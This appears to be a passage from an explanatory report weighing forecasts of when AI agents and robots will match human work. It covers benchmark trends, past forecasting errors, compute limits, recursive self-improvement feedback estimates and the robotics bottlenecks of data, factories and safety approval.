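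These forecasts are now mostly of historical interest. Agents can already train other models well enough for PostTrainBench to measure their skill, so at least one of the 2028 dates was too late. Some older dates were also too late. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, researchers gave even odds that AI would write a good school essay by 2026, but language models could do this by about 2023.

According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say AI won't do soon. Some of them say AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, though they otherwise seem to live as before. This makes it hard for survey designers to write a new list of specific, interesting questions, but it doesn't mean agents can already do the tasks that researchers won't rule out.

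The broadest recent forecast for office tasks extrapolates from a study that Mertens and colleagues updated in July 2026 to cover more than 6,000 text-based tasks and over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The researchers calculate that if the trend continues, models will complete most text-based tasks with 88–97% success by 2030.

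The success rate rose from 60% to 70% in 15 months, which raised the log-odds from 0.41 to 0.85, or by about 0.35 a year. If that pace continued to the middle of 2030, the log-odds would reach about 2.5, a success rate of 93%, which is well inside the researchers' range. But the pace on one test is a poor guide to the pace on another. This one is about 0.03 a month, while log-odds on the Remote Labor Index rose by 0.20 to 0.27 a month over the past year.

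The standard in that forecast is "minimally sufficient quality", so an agent could reach 93% and still hand in work that a client would want redone. The forecast also covers only tasks that a language model could plausibly do from text alone, which leaves out anything that involves operating a design program or phoning a supplier.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI forecast when agents could do tasks from his own job, and he set a higher standard: he would have to want to use the result. In February he gave agents a 10% chance of rebuilding his web interface by the end of 2026, a 5% chance of writing a newsletter article he liked, and a 10% chance of publishing an article online. The dates by which he gave them a 50% chance range from late 2027 to early 2029, depending on the task.

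Ho also cites METR's finding that time horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures, though they grew at about the same rate. Making up that difference takes five to seven doublings, or about three years at the two doublings a year that Ho assumes. If the superforecasters are right that agents will manage eight-hour software tasks in 2028, visual computer tasks of the same length might follow around 2031. The lag may have shrunk since February, because AI companies have put a lot of effort into computer use.

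The earliest forecast dates are for automating AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI automates research projects of several months by mid-2028, soon after OpenAI's own target. The paper gives reasons to think AI research will be automated before most other work, since it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and belongs to the companies that build the models. These dates are therefore a poor guide to when AI will automate other work such as bookkeeping, and especially physical work such as plumbing.

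### Robots and skilled trades

Most of the forecasts in the table don't cover physical work. Metaculus's second question comes closest to a skilled trade, because it requires a system to assemble a model car. The crowd forecasts that one system will meet all of the question's requirements in October 2032, so a robot could well assemble the car earlier.

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers gave even odds that AI would drive a lorry better than a person by 2027, do a shop assistant's work by 2031 and do a surgeon's by 2053. The lorry-driving date looks hardest to judge, given how long driverless taxis have taken to spread beyond parts of a few cities. The clerks at Andon Market aren't evidence against the 2031 date, because the question was about what machines can do, and the clerks' employer may just like having them.

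In an old estimate, Benjie Holson gave 15 years for the gap in homes to close. Physical Intelligence's quick results on his list of chores suggest that this may have been too long, but they don't show when a robot could do all of them in any home.

The surveys also imply a latest date for automating plumbing. If researchers think machines will probably be able to do every task by 2042, that includes changing a tap. But the question about occupations puts the limit at 2098, and plumbing is the sort of occupation a respondent might name as one of the last to be automated. A 56-year range is too wide to be much help to an apprentice deciding whether to learn the trade.

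### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasting panels have often underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would rise. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament with 172 questions. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

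One such surprise isn't damning, because a few long shots should come true in a tournament with so many questions. But more recent forecasts have missed in the same direction. On 20 April 2026, when the institute's latest survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes.

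The experts' date of 2030 for eight-hour tasks may also have been too late. If the working week in METR's November update is a 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is a quarter to a sixth of that, as it was for many earlier models, then agents already complete four in five tasks of about seven to ten hours. This is a rough estimate because METR changed its tasks, but what the median expert expected in 2030 has either happened in 2026 or come very close. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is probably underestimating progress substantially.

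*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, in its authors' later judgment. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI taking over an AI company's coding in 2027 and then speeding up its research. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland says the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. They wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and accepted that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one.

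By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029. Three months later he had moved it to mid-2028, and in August the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier again. Lifland's median for AGI had moved later during 2025, from 2031 in April to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. The scenario can't be judged wrong until 2027 is over, but within a year of publishing it, the group no longer expected AI to progress that fast.

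Revisions of a year or more in either direction suggest that even careful forecasters don't know the date to within a couple of years. The revisions also suggest that the forecasters are paying attention to evidence.

The forecasts that were too late were mostly about scores on fixed tests, while those that were too early were about long chains of events or machines working in the physical world, such as a million robotaxis. This record is a good reason to move the experts' dates for benchmarks earlier. It is much weaker evidence about their date for AGI, because no forecast about whole occupations has come due. A panel that was four years too late about software tests could also be too late about law and accountancy, or it could be about right because the last parts of those jobs take a long time to automate.

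Ho estimates both when agents will be able to do his three test tasks and when he will lose his job. Once agents can do the tasks, he expects to spend "a handful more years" managing the agents and dealing with their odd weaknesses before he loses the job.

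## The argument for a quick closing, premise by premise

Few of the people who expect most gaps to close by about 2030 write their argument out in full. It needs something like these five premises:

1. AI models keep improving at roughly the recent pace on the things that tests measure.
2. Gains on tests carry over to ordinary work.
3. Present methods, with more of everything, will supply whatever agents still lack.
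4. AI speeds up AI research, so progress gets faster.
5. Robots catch up soon after software does.

The conclusion depends more on some of the five premises than on others. Faster AI research would mostly affect when the gaps close, and robots matter only for physical work. For office work, the argument requires that progress continues, that tests are a fair guide to real jobs, and that methods keep producing improvements until the gaps close.

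### Can progress keep up its pace?

GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the newer model scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. It also scored 6.2 points higher on GDPval v2, an internal test built from longer projects. OpenAI chose which results to publish, but METR's time horizons and the Remote Labor Index have also risen quickly.

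Much of this progress comes from companies training models with more computing power, or compute, and researchers finding algorithms that use it more efficiently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. Together, these gains are equivalent to having about 13 times as much compute each year as the year before.

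The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. The total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, which is slower than training runs have grown, so the largest runs take up a growing share of the world's chips. That can't continue indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues also name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits.

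If training compute stopped growing while algorithms improved as before, a rough calculation suggests that progress would slow to ln 3 / ln 13.5, or about 42% of its current pace, because capability scores tend to rise with the logarithm of compute. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months would become about 8.5 months. After three years, an agent that starts with a time horizon of one working week would reach about 19 weeks, instead of about 1,000.

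The real slowdown could be worse, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. But 19 weeks is longer than most projects an office gives to one person. Even if compute stopped growing entirely, agents could finish many long projects, though they would fail about half of those at the limit of their horizon. Growth also seems unlikely to stop in the next year or two, since better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although investors still finance most of their spending.

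Companies can also slow down on purpose. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training of its most powerful models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It estimated that monitoring these models would take about 20% more compute than the models themselves use, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases, and gives the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as an example.

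So far the delays have been short. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra but released its successor within two months. When one company pauses, its customers can go elsewhere. Using an extra 20% of compute for monitoring would cause a one-time delay of about two months if a company's compute grows as fast as the supply of chips.

A slowdown that covered every company would matter much more. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to combine continued development with coordinated slowdowns when researchers need time to build confidence in safety. If governments enforced a long halt, agents could still improve through better harnesses and cheaper attempts, but gaps that only a stronger model could close would stay open until the halt ended.

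### Do better scores mean better work?

The rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores is some of the best evidence that progress carries over to ordinary work. But the index excludes any job that involves dealing with the client, and other benchmarks leave out much more.

In *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, Zora Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford measured how much computer-based work agent benchmarks leave out. They had a language model match more than 10,000 examples from 43 benchmarks to a US government list of what people do at work. The list included 5,806 computer-based activities. Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of these activities, and GDPval, the broadest, covered 47.8%.

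The examples also come disproportionately from software:

| Type of work | Benchmark examples | US workers | Examples per million workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing and mathematics | 8,622 | 5.2 million | About 1,660 |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 18.2 million | About 175 |
| Management | 676 | 11 million | About 60 |

Coverage is a generous measure, because the model counted a list-sorting exercise as an example of writing and maintaining computer programs, which involves much more than sorting lists. But agents may still do well at activities that no benchmark covers. Mertens and colleagues, for instance, found broad, steady improvement across the labour market. The coverage figures are therefore a reason to be uncertain whether agents can do management and office work, not evidence that they can't.

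Even in software, the field that benchmarks cover best, AI's gains shrink before they reach customers. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads had not risen to match.

One simple explanation is that writing code is only part of producing a release. Suppose coding is a third of the work, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing changes and fixing what breaks. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the team can make about 27% more releases. The one-third is invented, but the calculation shows how agents could be excellent at coding and still increase output only modestly.

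The 30% figure doesn't show whether agents can't do the rest of the work or developers just haven't handed it over. If an accountant tries an agent for a month and then goes back to doing the books herself, that is fairly good evidence of a problem, but an accountant who has never tried one provides no evidence about what agents can do. Most economic statistics mix these cases.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 12 signs of explosive, AI-driven growth in the American economy. By May, seven showed no evidence of such growth, three showed mild evidence and two strong evidence. One of those two, the share of income going to owners of capital, had already been rising for a long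 time.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's payroll data are a stronger hint that employers are replacing some work with AI. Since ChatGPT appeared, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Young people's employment has done worse in occupations where users tend to hand whole tasks to AI. But a Danish study found a similar pattern by age that was unrelated to whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI, so something else may be contributing.

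None of these figures is strong evidence that agents lack ability, because a capable agent that nobody uses wouldn't appear in them. Evidence from people who are keen to use agents is more useful. OpenAI's researchers have strong reasons to give agents work, and Naam finds that the length of task their agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR-style forecasts predicted. He concludes that the gap between tests and real work is widening.

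If he is right, this is a serious objection, because forecasters can take the date when agents pass a test and add a few years only if the lag is constant. If the lag is widening, the date of the test is almost useless to them. But four months of data from one company is a short record, and researchers may give agents harder jobs as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

If gains on tests carry over only to work that resembles the tests, a quick closing is still plausible for much of coding, data analysis and document work, but much less plausible for running a café or managing a team.

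### Are present methods enough?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doesn't think language models will be enough to reach human-level intelligence, even with more training and better harnesses. In September 2026, Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* quoted him as calling them "not a viable path" to it. He has long argued that text teaches a model too little about how the physical world behaves. Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, similarly argues that artificial general intelligence will require new ideas, and that AI companies have so far shown only faster coding.

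The best reply is that some gaps have closed anyway. In spring 2026, a critic could have cited ARC-AGI-3 as an example of what language models lack. By September, GPT-6 Astra, which is still a language model, had scored nearly 100% on it in a harness that preserved its reasoning. Agents have even begun to improve with practice at a board game.

Whether these gaps closed without a new method depends on what counts as a new method. Marcus credits recent gains to harnesses and to symbolic tools, which are ordinary programs that follow explicit rules. He sees this combination as the hybrid approach he had recommended all along. Training models to reason at length before they answer was also fairly new in 2024, around the time that METR's trend sped up. Developers have kept adding new ideas to language models without having to replace them.

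An employer doesn't care whether an agent that can do the accounts is a pure neural network. When a gap closes depends more on when the next useful idea arrives, and nobody can schedule that. Some missing abilities may need only a better harness. Others, such as knowing when to abandon a research idea or feeling a screw thread catch, have improved less visibly.

LeCun could also be right about human-level intelligence while most gaps close on schedule, because each gap concerns one task and human-level intelligence includes everything people can do. An agent might file a firm's tax returns correctly for 20 years without ever learning as flexibly as a child does. His objection applies most directly to jobs that require learning something that isn't in any training data, like Nadia's at the complaints desk. If agents need a breakthrough to do those jobs, we can't use recent trends to forecast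 when they will be able to do them.

### Does AI research by AI speed up progress?

AI companies are handing a growing share of their research to their own models. If this trend goes far enough, it would lead to an AI system that designs and builds its own successor, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company hasn't reached this point and that reaching it isn't inevitable, but warns that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

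Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no additional researchers or chips. Better algorithms make a model more capable, a more capable model makes research more productive, and more productive research finds better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the result when the cause changes by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of the three:

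S = (algorithms from research) × (research from capability) × (capability from algorithms)

When S is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one and progress accelerates by itself, but when S is below 1, each gain is smaller than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the link from research to algorithms equal to 1. They take the link from algorithms to capability to be about 6.5, based on Epoch AI's data. S therefore exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. They roughly estimate the actual increase at 9%, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. That gives S = 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59.

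A loop this strong would still speed up progress a good deal. A gain of 1 leads to further gains of 0.59, 0.34, 0.20 and so on, for a total of about 2.4 including the first. If chips and staff kept growing as before, progress would eventually settle at about 2.4 times its pace without the loop.

The answer depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort only tripled, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. But effort may also have grown faster, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

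Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop is much weaker. In September he estimated that it would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he measures strength in the same way, S is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop would eventually speed up progress by only 11–25%. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's reasons, which include diminishing returns to research and the lack of any visible acceleration. It also describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the one before.

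METR, which had unusually deep access to Anthropic, reported in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI's growing role in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

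This was a change from September, when Anthropic had found no sustained doubling. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model, had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Mowshowitz attributes part of the later increase to including unreleased models, which raised one estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

A loop with S between 0.5 and 0.6 would eventually produce roughly a doubling, so a doubling doesn't show that progress has become self-sustaining. A doubling is harder to reconcile with Naam's estimate, although the bottom of METR's range is close to the top of his.

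The doubling is also open to doubt. METR relied on Anthropic's own capability index and on data that outsiders can't check, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* points out that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the public version of the index and has now drawn level. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore be Anthropic catching up, which can't continue for long now that it has drawn level.

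In its system card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI rates Astra as High for AI self-improvement and the cheaper Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Astra is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released outside the company. The rating is based on tests in which a model has to find out why a research experiment failed, write faster code for an OpenAI chip, shorten the training of a small language model, improve an existing model through further training, and compete on machine-learning problems.

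All five tests have a known answer or a number to improve, so good results are weak evidence that Astra can choose a research direction. That includes its gain on the small-model test, which Mowshowitz calls a huge jump. OpenAI's own staff still think people are better at choosing a direction.

Cunningham and colleagues account for this limitation. In one version of their model, AI rapidly gets better at optimising algorithms but not much better at the broader work that most of the economy needs. An AI system that can train its successor in half the time may still fail to notice that a supplier is being vague about dates. The remaining gaps in this broader work might then close no faster than before, even while AI research accelerates.

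They also expect growth spurts. Suppose two essential parts of training each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls by only about half, because the other part still needs as much as before. Similarly, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed.

Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, both at METR, don't think such limits settle the question. In a July note, METR (2026), they write that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, argues that AI research has a lot in common with mathematics, because in both a model can make many discoveries by combining skill with far more persistence than a person has. The agents that gave up on their research questions with most of the budget unspent are a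 counterexample, but better models or harnesses might make agents more persistent.

The argument for a quick closing can hold even if the loop is weak, because it requires only steady progress, and models were improving quickly before anyone measured an acceleration. Noahpinion doubts that the debate about an intelligence explosion is the right one to have. If the loop did become self-sustaining, the gaps in coding and AI research would probably close very soon, and past trends would be a poor guide to the other gaps.

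Courts could also weaken the loop. EconoTimes reports that California non-profits are suing five groups of AI developers to bar more capable systems and to stop AI from autonomously conducting research into such systems.

### Will robots follow soon after?

An optimist about robots can point out that better AI helps with almost every part of the problem. Agents can write control software, suggest designs for hands and run thousands of simulated trials overnight. Many household robots already use models related to the ones that do office work. If AI makes AI researchers much more productive, it should do the same for robotics researchers.

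A robot company also needs data, factories and safety approval, however clever its design. Recording enough hours is probably the easiest part of the data problem. A hundred people with the right equipment could record as many hours as the 2026 BEHAVIOR demonstrations in two and a half working days. Variety is harder to get, because a company would need recordings from a great many kitchens to cover most kinds of rusted nut. An AI system in a data centre can't collect those recordings, and simulation is only a partial substitute for them.

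Factories take longer to multiply. Figure's production line makes fewer than 9,000 humanoids a year. Reaching ten million a year would take about ten years if output doubled every year, or a little over six if it tripled. AI might design a better factory quickly, but somebody still has to build it and find suppliers of motors and gearboxes.

This limit affects how widely robots spread more than what they can do. A gap in ability closes when a robot can reliably change the tap in any ordinary kitchen, even if only 50 such robots exist. Low production would still slow progress towards that ability somewhat, because fewer robots at work would produce fewer recordings of what goes wrong.

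The delay from safety approval depends on what regulators demand. The rule that applied to driverless cars works here too. To show with 95% confidence that a home robot injures people less than once in 100,000 hours, its maker would need about 300,000 hours without an injury. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would log those hours in under six weeks. For a standard of one injury in ten million hours, the same fleet would need about ten years. A company that changes the robot's software every few months might have to restart the count after each change.

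The main reason to doubt that robots will follow quickly is the record of driverless cars, which took almost 13 years to get from the Urban Challenge to a taxi service open to the public.

Even if robots lag by ten years, agents could close most of the gaps in computer work. They could also take over parts of many physical businesses and hire people to do the rest, as Luna does in the San Francisco shop. An agent running a plumbing firm might take calls, order parts and send bills, while a plumber changes the taps.
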